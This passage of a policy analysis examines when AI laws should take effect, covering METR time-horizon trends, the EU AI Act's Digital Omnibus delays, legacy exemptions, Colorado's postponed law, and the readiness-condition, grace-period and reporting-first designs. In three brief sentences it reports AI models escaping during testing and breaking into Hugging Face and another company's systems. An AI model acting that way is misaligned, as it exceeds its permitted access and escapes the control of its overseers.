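Small errors in the doubling time make a large difference to these figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would still put growth over 16 months anywhere between 16-fold and 31-fold. A change in the trend itself would matter more. The faster rate describes recent progress better, but nobody knows whether it will last until the Annex III duties start in December 2027.

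### What task length leaves out

A 22-fold increase in task length does not mean that the danger, a regulator's workload or even the models' capability has grown 22-fold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that task length has grown exponentially.

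Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. It adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate, because the remaining failures become more complicated to fix.

Growth may be slower in ordinary workplaces too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. The ratios are rough because Naam converted scores on another index into METR's units, but they are a good reason not to apply the 22-fold figure to all office work.

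A hiring tool can rank women unfairly whether the model behind it can complete ten-minute or ten-hour software tasks. An authority's workload depends more on how many such tools are on sale, how many applicants complain and how hard companies fight each case. Regulators also care about rare failures, which a 50% success rate does not measure. METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 varied tasks for each band of task length.

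Task length is more relevant to the AI Office, because the tests include cybersecurity and a model that can do a day's technical work unaided may also be able to carry out a cyberattack. The risk also depends on the model's safeguards and who can use it.

### Products that legislators did not have in mind

The longer the gap between a law's enactment and its enforcement, the more likely the first cases will involve products legislators had not considered. The Digital Omnibus added the AI Act's ninth ban, on systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, two years after the first eight. In the recitals, the European Union attributed the addition to "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of such systems. The ban took effect almost 30 months after the Act was enacted.

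Apps that undress people in photographs existed before 2024, so legislators could have banned them in the original Act. The apps have since become more common, but the ban is a weaker example of technology overtaking the law than the recital suggests. It still shows that a list of harmful uses can need updating before most of the law has started to apply.

Legislators wrote the new ban with further change in mind. It covers systems intended to make these images and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without adequate safeguards. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably works, so a company cannot keep relying on a filter that was good in 2026. A duty like this should remain effective over a long gap better than one that names a particular technique. It is also harder for small companies to follow, because they have to keep track of the state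 of the art.

General wording leaves some new cases unsettled. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

METR's tests show how quickly knowledge of AI can go out of date. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, using about 170 tasks. A year later, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to the analysts' choices as models solved most of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November report used new, longer tasks.

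So a specialist organisation needed harder tests within about 14 months. The AI Act's gap for Annex III systems is 42 months, three times as long. If a regulator designed its tests of advanced models at enactment and first used them after a gap that long, it would probably find that nearly every model passed. Running the tests also takes staff time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not cover every important release.

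Technical standards face a similar problem. When the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had been out for two months. Nguyen and Fithian put its time horizon at 4 minutes. The first standard to give companies a presumption of compliance did so in October 2026. By then, the best public models were approaching or had reached tasks that take a person more than a day, as Kinniment and colleagues reported the following month. The figures come from different sets of tasks, so the ratio between them means little, but AI capabilities were clearly changing while the committee wrote the standards. The first standard, on quality management, should become outdated slowly, but those on robustness and cybersecurity are more likely to need early revision.

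Much of what a regulator learns stays useful when AI models change. Investigators will still need to know how to request documents, preserve evidence and hear a company's defence. It therefore makes sense for regulators to build procedures early, choose specific tests shortly before the duties start, and set aside money to replace those tests later.

### Products that stay exempt

Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts a system from the high-risk duties if it was on the market before they started, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The Digital Omnibus tied this cut-off to the new start dates, so Annex III systems can now qualify if they enter the market before December 2027, and Annex I systems if they do so before August 2028.

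Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the exemption covers a "type and model" of system, not individual copies. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the start date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting any of the new requirements. The recital calls this a grace period, but it has no end date for systems meant only for private customers. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and the Act's bans apply to every system regardless of age.

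Suppose Alder sells its hiring tool to one supermarket chain in November 2027, and Birch starts selling a nearly identical tool in January 2028. Birch must manage the risk of bias, document its system and complete the required assessment before its first sale. The Act doesn't require Alder to do any of this, even if it sells the unchanged tool to hundreds of other private employers in 2028 or later. If Alder rebuilds the tool's method for ranking applicants in June 2028, the new version must comply in full.

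With a later start date, more products are exempt. If employers can choose from 100 hiring tools in August 2026 and ten new ones appear each month, the number of exempt tools rises from 100 under the original date to 260 under the new one. The next table shows how many would still be exempt in December 2028, depending on how often sellers make significant changes and assuming that no seller withdraws a tool.

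| Half of the exempt tools change significantly every | Still exempt under the original date | Still exempt under the new date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 20 | 130 |
| 3 months | Almost none | 16 |

Tools built on general-purpose models will probably be nearer the bottom row. METR added seven new models from three companies to its chart between February and May 2026, and a seller that never switches to a newer model will soon have an outdated product. Most of these tools could therefore lose the exemption within a year or two. The exemption should last much longer for AI built into medical devices, or for a bank's credit-scoring formula that works well enough that the bank has little reason to change it.

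This estimate assumes that switching to a new model counts as a significant change. Neither Article 111(2) nor recital 39 gives examples of such a change. A seller could argue that the switch is not significant because its tool still takes the same applications, applies the same criteria and produces the same kind of list. The recital is also ambiguous about small updates, because it exempts units whose design "remains unchanged" but applies the duties only after a significant change. An authority may also struggle to prove that a design has changed, since the seller of an exempt tool does not have to keep documentation of the old version.

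The exemption can also discourage improvements. If Alder discovers that its tool ranks older applicants unfairly and only a redesign would fix this, the redesign would trigger the full set of duties. Discrimination law still gives Alder a reason to act, but the cheapest response may be a small patch that fixes only part of the problem.

Legislators had a reasonable case for some exemption. Without one, sellers would have to make every existing product comply by the same day, and employers might lose tools they depend on. A time limit on the exemption for private customers, like the 2030 deadline for public authorities, would have kept most of the exemption's benefit while ensuring that old products eventually complied.

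### What can legislators gain by waiting?

A delay gives legislators time to see which harms are common and which were mostly theoretical. They wrote in recital 2 of the Omnibus that experience with the parts of the AI Act already in force can inform the rest. National authorities that enforce the bans before December 2027 will have some of that experience.

Standards can also improve. Manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI have to follow both medical device law and the AI Act. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that cover both, so that manufacturers do not test and document the same thing twice. These standards have to build on the standards for the AI Act itself, most of which do not yet exist.

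Compliance may also get cheaper, as it did for American companies after regulators simplified the auditing rules under section 404. AI could cut the cost of testing, but it is not yet good at designing the tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it" within a year, so testing may be cheaper by 2028, but legislators should not count on it.

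*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding when to adopt AI and shows that faster progress can make waiting more attractive. Suppose a company that waits has an 80% chance of finding the later technology worth buying. A company that buys now has a system that can absorb only half of the later improvements, but its experience lets it get 20% more out of each one it absorbs. For each unit of future progress, the company that waits expects to gain 0.8 and the early buyer 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so faster progress favors waiting. If the early buyer's system could absorb 90% of the improvements, it would gain 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and faster progress would favor buying now.

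The same reasoning applies loosely to laws. If a regulator can easily update its tests, fast progress is a poor reason to postpone them. A detailed rule that takes years to amend is more like a system that cannot be upgraded. The comparison fails in one respect, because a company that waits bears the losses itself, but when a legislature waits, much of the harm falls on people such as job applicants, who had no say in the decision.

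### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

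*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, partly explains why late control is so hard. People and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it. For example, an employer that has closed half its recruitment department because software ranks the applicants will oppose a rule that makes the software slower or more expensive.

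A related idea is the "pacing problem." *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes science and technology as accelerating while legal and ethical oversight has slowed. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to AI and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

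Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, treats Collingridge's dilemma as essentially a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two call for different remedies. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would have lacked the knowledge to write good rules for AI agents in 2019. Knowing exactly what to write would not be enough either, because a parliament that needed five years to agree would still act too late.

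Phasing in a law can soften the dilemma. The legislature establishes its authority early, while companies can still adapt cheaply, and settles the details later, when it knows more. But it can lose influence before the duties start. Companies sign up customers and build products around the existing rules, which gives them stronger reasons to ask for another delay. By granting a legacy exemption to products already on the market, the legislature gives up part of its control in advance.

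*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was impossible to overcome. He advised spending less effort on predicting a technology's effects and more on making decisions that are easy to change, correct or reverse. For an AI law, that favours starting with modest duties that legislators can tighten later over waiting until they are confident enough to write the final version.

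### When is waiting worth it?

Suppose a duty to test hiring software would prevent €2 million of harm a month if it started today, and a better version, based on a year of learning, would prevent €3 million a month. The table compares four choices over five years.

| Choice | Harm prevented |
| --- | --- |
| Start today and never improve the duty | €120 million |
| Wait a year and start with the better duty | €144 million |
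| Wait a year, learn nothing and start with the original duty | €96 million |
| Start today and improve the duty after a year | €168 million |

Waiting does better than starting with a rule that never changes, provided that someone learns from the delay. Starting now and improving the rule later does €24 million better than waiting. The best argument for waiting is therefore that companies would have to pay for compliance twice, but in this example it succeeds only if the second round would cost them more than €24 million. The extra cost is probably small for record-keeping, but it could be large for a testing system that a company has to replace when the official standard arrives.

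The table also assumes that regulators learn as much during a delay as they would by enforcing the duty. This makes waiting look better than it is, because some problems become visible only when companies have to produce evidence.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a decision-maker who learns about a dangerous technology both by using it and by letting time pass. Restraint today delays the benefits but preserves the option of stopping later, which is valuable if the technology cannot be undone. Waiting in this model means holding back the technology, whereas postponing a law usually lets companies keep releasing products. The model therefore gives legislators a reason to start early where harm is irreversible.

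The paper also gives evidence for the other side, judging that the 2023 call for a pause in training powerful AI looks premature in hindsight because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. But the paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and one good outcome so far is weak evidence about risks that grow with capability.

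The Omnibus partly follows this logic. Its ban on making intimate images without consent started less than five months after the regulation's date, and the recitals describe the possible harm to victims as serious and lasting. The regulation postponed the duties on hiring software by 16 months. An applicant rejected by biased software can sometimes win compensation or apply elsewhere, so that harm is easier to repair, but only if they find out about it. But people who miss a year's pay or a place at university may never fully catch up.

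Governments have most control over whether they use the time before a law starts. The European Commission used it during the delay to MiFID II, but Chile mostly did not before its data protection law was due to start.

A second delay can do more harm than the first even if it isn't longer. If the number of applicants ranked by software doubles every year, a second year without the duties exposes twice as many people as the first. Legislators who have postponed a duty once should therefore need a stronger reason to postpone it again.

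## How can a law tie its start date to the regulator's readiness?

Legislators can delay a duty until preparations are complete, leave time between the start of a duty and the first fines, or begin with duties that are easy to enforce. These designs mainly determine who bears the consequences if the regulator is late, and none of them makes it ready sooner.

| Design | What starts the main duties | Who bears most of the cost of late preparation |
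| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed date | The calendar | Companies if the date holds, the public if legislators move it |
| Readiness condition with a long-stop date | An official decision that preparations are complete, or the long-stop date | The public, until the long-stop date |
| Duties now, fines later | The calendar, with penalties to follow | Companies that comply early, and people harmed before penalties start |
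| Reporting first | The calendar, after a period in which companies only report | The public, though it learns more in the meantime |
| Automated compliance | A finding that software can do most of the compliance work cheaply | The public, with no limit unless the law sets one |

### Colorado's fixed date moved twice

In May 2024 Colorado enacted what its supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, meant to protect people from discrimination when companies use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators set a start date of February 2026 and later moved it to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the second date, the governor signed a replacement whose duties start on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The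 original law never took effect, and the new duties start about 31 months after it was enacted.

The replacement law requires less of companies. They must tell people when an automated tool will influence an important decision, explain unfavourable outcomes and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. They no longer have to assess a tool's impact, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law firm attributes the change to worries about overregulation, and cites federal pressure on state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own rules. The EU agreement probably had little influence. Negotiators reached it on 6 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), five days after Colorado's senators introduced their bill.

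The fixed date did not make the regulator prepare. Colorado's attorney general, who enforces the law, had not begun writing rules by spring 2026 and had promised not to enforce the law until they were finished, the National Law Review reported. To correct this, the replacement law's sections on rule-writing took effect as soon as the governor signed it, which gave the attorney general seven and a half months to finish the rules by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office released a first draft on 11 August and promised a revised one by 23 September. The revision came on 6 October, and the public hearing was on 26 October. The final rules do not appear to have come out by early December.

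Companies will have a few weeks at most to study the final rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for duties to start no earlier than 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind future decisions and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. The delay the Chamber wants is long, but it is right that informal leniency is a poor substitute for a fixed start date.

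### A court order that waits for the rules

The duties will start on 1 January, but the attorney general will probably be unable to enforce them that day. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case. All three parties then asked the court to suspend the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted the request on 27 April and also covered any replacement law from the same legislative session.

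Under the order, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to ask for an injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The attorney general cannot investigate or penalise any breach that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the final rules are adopted on 15 December 2026, for example, xAI has until 12 January 2027 to file. If the court then takes three months to decide, it rules on 12 April, and the protection covers breaches up to 26 April.

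Under the court's order, a company that breaks the law in February would be permanently safe from enforcement, even if xAI loses. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reads the order the same way. The court has no deadline for its ruling, so the order works like a readiness condition without a long-stop date, although no legislator voted for it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October, and nothing suggests that the court has changed the order since.

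Even after that, until 2030 the attorney general must give a company notice and 60 days to correct a breach if correction is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This gives each company its own grace period. It is fairer than a general one to a business that makes an honest mistake in 2028, but it also lets a company wait for a notice before it complies.

### A start date that waits for a decision

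The European Commission proposed an explicit readiness condition for the AI Act's high-risk duties in November 2025. It had four steps:

1. The Commission would check whether companies had enough support to comply. This support could include harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines.
2. It would adopt a decision confirming that the support was available.
3. The Annex III duties would start six months after the decision, and the Annex I duties 12 months after it.
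4. If the decision came too late or never came, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have started the Annex III duties on 1 September 2027 and the Annex I duties on 1 March 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when the Annex III duties started, because the long-stop date would have come first.

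The condition did not depend on whether the regulators were ready. The Commission gave late national authorities as one reason for the delay, but its decision would have considered only whether support for companies was ready. If the standards had been ready in March 2027 and Austria still had no authority, the duties would have started there that September with nobody to enforce them.

It was also vague, because the support "may include" standards, specifications and guidelines. The Commission could have declared companies ready based on guidelines alone or waited for the last standard. It would often have been judging its own work, since it writes the guidelines and can adopt common specifications. Political pressure could have sped up or delayed the decision. Companies represented on the standards committees would have had a reason to work slowly, though only until the long-stop date.

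### Why did Parliament and the Council choose fixed dates?

Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's two long-stop dates and removed the rest of the mechanism, most likely because companies wanted to know the date. The CADE Project's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* had described the proposal as a "moving target", because the Commission could start the countdown whenever it judged the support adequate. Six months' notice is also short for a company that needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard.

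The European Union does not directly explain the change in the final regulation. In recital 40, the legislators cite legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays, and turn the condition into a request that the Commission have its support measures ready in time. If the measures are late, companies must comply without them, as they would also have had to do after the long-stop date in the Commission's version.

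The condition could only have started the duties earlier than the fixed dates, so Parliament and the Council gave up some possible months of protection in return for certainty. They probably gave up little, because only one harmonised standard was available by October 2026, and the Annex III duties would have started on the same day under both designs unless the Commission had made its decision by June 2027.

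The Commission never published a formal comparison of a fixed date and a readiness condition. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no options it could meaningfully test and compare. But these two were such options, and a comparison could have estimated how likely the standards were to arrive before June 2027.

### What if the law is silent about late rules?

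If legislators don't specify whether late rules delay enforcement, a court may have to decide. California voters approved a stronger privacy law in November 2020. The law required a new agency to finish its regulations by 1 July 2022 and enforcement to start on 1 July 2023. The agency finished its first set on 29 March 2023, almost nine months late, and had still not written rules on three topics, including automated decisions.

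The California Chamber of Commerce sued, arguing that voters had set the two dates a year apart to give businesses 12 months to prepare. On 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement was due to start, a trial court agreed and barred the agency from enforcing any new regulation until 12 months after that regulation became final. For the first set, that meant 29 March 2024. The agency could still enforce the statute itself and the older regulations.

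A state appeal court reversed the decision on 9 February 2024. It found that the law set a date for enforcement and did not clearly require enforcement to wait until a year after the regulations. It also noted that voters had wanted to strengthen privacy, which a delay would not do. The court observed that businesses could instead ask a judge to order a late agency to finish its work.

The businesses lost the case but still got most of the delay they wanted, which had lasted more than seven months and had only seven weeks left by the time of the reversal. The agency's rules on automated decisions were also due in July 2022, but they apply from 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. Companies got that gap of four and a half years without needing a court, because there were no specific rules to comply with.

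Drafters can avoid this kind of dispute with one sentence. It can either keep the enforcement date even if the rules are late, or start any duty that depends on a rule a set number of months after that rule is final.

### Duties now, fines later in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they use generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which covers areas such as health care, hiring and loans. They must also label AI-generated content and manage the risks of high-impact systems. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act and can impose fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000.

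The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines should not come before late January 2027. It said that until then it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. It also opened a help desk for companies.

This grace period was for companies more than for the regulator, since the ministry already existed. Companies seem to have needed it. In December 2025, the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups, and 98% said they had no system in place to comply. Start-ups that dislike a law have some reason to exaggerate how unprepared they are, but even a much lower figure would mean that most were not ready.

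The first year cannot show whether the threat of fines changes behaviour, because there was no such threat. It is also a weak test of the design, because a large company that ignores the Act risks only $20,000 even after the grace period ends. Suspending the fines therefore changes its incentives much less than the EU's one-year grace period did for providers of general-purpose models, who can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

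The most obvious way to abuse this design is to keep extending the grace period, so it is safer for the legislature to set the end date. The EU wrote one into the AI Act. South Korea's grace period is a ministry policy that lasts "at least a year" with no end date, so the ministry can extend it without a vote in parliament. American regulators similarly kept postponing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's auditing duty for small companies, and the duty never started.

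### Reporting first in California and New York

A regulator needs less expertise to check whether a company has published a document than to judge whether an AI model is safe. Legislators can therefore start with reporting duties and use the reports to write better rules later. California and New York have both passed laws of this kind for the most advanced models.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect three months later, on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

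New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and legislators amended in 2026, imposes similar duties on developers from 1 January 2027. They have 72 hours to report an incident. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, write rules and publish annual reports.

These laws support part of the case for starting with reporting duties. California started its duties within three months because the attorney general did not need a technical standard to enforce them. Outsiders can also help check whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied this, but the group could make such a specific accusation only because the framework was public.

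The evidence that regulators learn before they have to judge is weaker. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the attorney general brings the cases, so the attorney general gains experience from the reports only if the office shares what it learns. The office publishes its first annual summary of incidents in 2027, a year after the duties started. New York comes closer to the design because one office will both receive reports and write rules, but it has not yet started that work.

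Neither law includes a second stage, so legislators in both states would have to pass another law before a regulator could reject a developer's safety measures as inadequate. Companies can argue that the reporting duties are enough, and this is the easiest way to abuse the design. If the original law set a date for the main duties, those who want to stop at reporting would have to persuade legislators to change it.

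A regulator also learns only what the law requires companies to report. SB 53's list of incidents includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. A model that breaks into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might not count as an incident if nobody got hurt. If legislators start with reporting because they do not yet know which risks matter most, they should define incidents broadly or let the regulator add to the list.

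### Waiting until software can do the compliance work

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier of the Institute for Law and AI proposed tying the start date to AI's abilities instead in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). They expect AI systems to become able to do many compliance tasks cheaply, such as drafting documents and running tests. Legislators could pass a law now and let it take effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. This would reduce the risk of regulating too early and help small companies, which find compliance costs hardest to bear.

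Suppose testing a hiring tool for bias costs €20,000 in specialists' time, and a law starts the duty to test once software on the open market can do the job for €1,000. The price has to halve a little more than four times before the duty starts. That takes about 13 months if the price halves every three months, and more than four years if it halves every year.

Faster AI progress would bring the duty forward, which is an advantage over a fixed date that legislators chose when progress looked slower. But the condition measures the cost to companies, not the danger to the public. A hiring tool does the same harm whether testing it costs €20,000 or €1,000. The hardest tasks to automate may also be the most important, such as designing a test for a danger nobody has seen before.

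Both developers and sellers of compliance software could manipulate the condition. A large developer could build a good compliance tool and keep it private so that the duty never starts, though competition between sellers would limit this. A seller could exaggerate what its product does so that the duty starts early and creates customers, but an independent test of the software would limit that. The law would still need a long-stop date, because the software may never be good enough.

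Cheap software would help companies more directly than it would help the regulator. The regulator could receive thousands of polished reports in the first month and have nobody to check them. It could use AI to sort them, but it would still need people to decide which companies to investigate and to defend those decisions in court.

### Does a readiness condition reward whoever stalls?

The main objection to a readiness condition is that anyone who can stall the preparations can delay the law without winning an argument about whether it should exist. A government can leave posts empty, a legislature can withhold money, companies can slow down a standards committee, and opponents can sue.

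Stalling can also delay a law with a fixed start date. Late preparation helped to postpone the EU's high-risk rules and Chile's data protection law, both of which had fixed dates, and Colorado replaced its law before its attorney general had written any rules. But people who want to move a fixed date need a majority to pass a new law, usually in public. That is not always difficult, since Colorado's Senate approved the replacement by 34 votes to 1. Under a readiness condition, they need only keep a required step unfinished. The objection therefore has force, and legislators have four ways to answer it.

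A long-stop date limits how much anyone can gain by stalling. It works only if people expect it to hold, and legislators can postpone it like any other date. It also does nothing to make the regulator ready. If the date arrives before the regulator is ready, the country has a duty that nobody can enforce, and some of the people who caused the delay will argue for postponing the duty.

Legislators can also fix the regulator's funding in the law, so that a government cannot delay the duties by underfunding it, but the amount has to be realistic. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for 2026–27, on the assumption that it needs 0.4 of an additional post. That is two days a week of one person's time for a law that covers jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public services. The EU instead left the AI Office's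 38 extra posts to its annual budget. Fixed funding protects a regulator better from neglect than from hostility, because legislators can still reduce it, as Congress did when it cut the US consumer finance bureau's maximum funding.

A central authority can step in where a local one is missing. Under the US Clean Air Act, if a state fails to submit an adequate pollution plan, the federal Environmental Protection Agency must write one within two years unless the state corrects the problem first. This gives states that want to control their own plans a reason to act. The EU could similarly let the AI Office enforce the high-risk duties in any member state that has not named an authority. But the Office already has too few people for its own work, and some governments might leave enforcement to it to save money. Charging those governments for the work would remove that incentive and, if they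 paid early enough, ease the staff shortage.

The fourth answer is to publish the test of readiness in advance. For the Software Authority, the test might require a head in post, 30 trained investigators, published procedures and final guidance. Anyone could then see what was missing and who was responsible. An independent auditor should decide whether the regulator passes, because a government that wants a delay could otherwise declare its own regulator unready. Britain's National Audit Office showed that auditors can do this kind of work when it examined Ofcom's preparations before the Online Safety Act passed.

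Governments may also be tempted to satisfy a checklist only on paper. India's Data Protection Board formally existed for months before it had members. A practice case would be harder to fake if the Authority had to request a company's test records, hear its defence and write a decision within a set time. The long-stop date and the published test work best together, because the test reveals a delay while there is still time to act.

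### One late regulator under four designs

The Hiring Software Act shows what the first four designs do with the same delay. Parliament adopts the Act on 1 March 2030 and expects the Software Authority to be ready on 1 September 2031. It is actually ready on 1 June 2032, nine months late. The four versions of the Act work as follows:

- **Fixed date:** sellers must test their software from 1 March 2032, and penalties apply from the same day.
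- **Readiness condition:** the duty and the penalties start six months after the Authority is ready, or on 1 March 2033 at the latest.
- **Duties now, fines later:** the duty starts on 1 March 2032, but penalties cover only breaches from 1 March 2033.
- **Reporting first:** sellers must publish what tests they have done, if any, from 1 March 2032. They must carry out proper tests from 1 March 2033. Penalties apply to each duty from its first day.

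| Design | Duty binds | First possible fine if the Authority is on time | First possible fine if it is nine months late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed date | 1 March 2032 | 1 March 2032 | 1 June 2032 |
| Readiness condition | 1 March 2032 if on time, 1 December 2032 if late | 1 March 2032 | 1 December 2032 |
| Duties now, fines later | 1 March 2032 | 1 March 2033 | 1 March 2033 |
| Reporting first: publishing | 1 March 2032 | 1 March 2032 | 1 June 2032 |
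| Reporting first: testing | 1 March 2033 | 1 March 2033 | 1 March 2033 |

Under the readiness condition, the Authority's nine-month delay postpones job applicants' protection by the full nine months. Under the fixed date, they lose three months of enforcement, because the Authority was supposed to be ready six months before the duty started. Under the one-year grace period, they lose no enforcement to the delay, but only because fines would have started late anyway.

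Suppose Birch sells an untested hiring tool in April 2032. Under the fixed date, Birch has broken the law, and the Authority can fine it after opening in June. Under the readiness condition, Birch has done nothing wrong. Under the grace period, Birch has broken the law but the Authority can never fine it for that sale, though an employer could demand test results or refuse to buy. Under the reporting version, Birch may sell the tool but must publish that the tool is untested. If Birch publishes nothing, the Authority can fine it from June.

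The fixed date looks best for applicants here because the example assumes that Parliament does not change it. If Parliament responds to the delay by postponing the duty for a year, sellers do not have to test anything until 1 March 2033, three months later than under the readiness condition. The fixed date is also hardest on sellers. If the Authority's guidance is as late as its staff, sellers have to comply for three months without it.

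If the delay is longer and the Authority is ready only on 1 September 2033, two years late, it cannot fine anyone before that day under any of the four designs. The designs differ only in which past breaches it can then punish. Under the fixed date, it can punish breaches from March 2032 onward. Under the readiness condition and the grace period, it can punish only those from March 2033 onward. Under the reporting version, it can punish missing reports from March 2032 and missing tests from March 2033.
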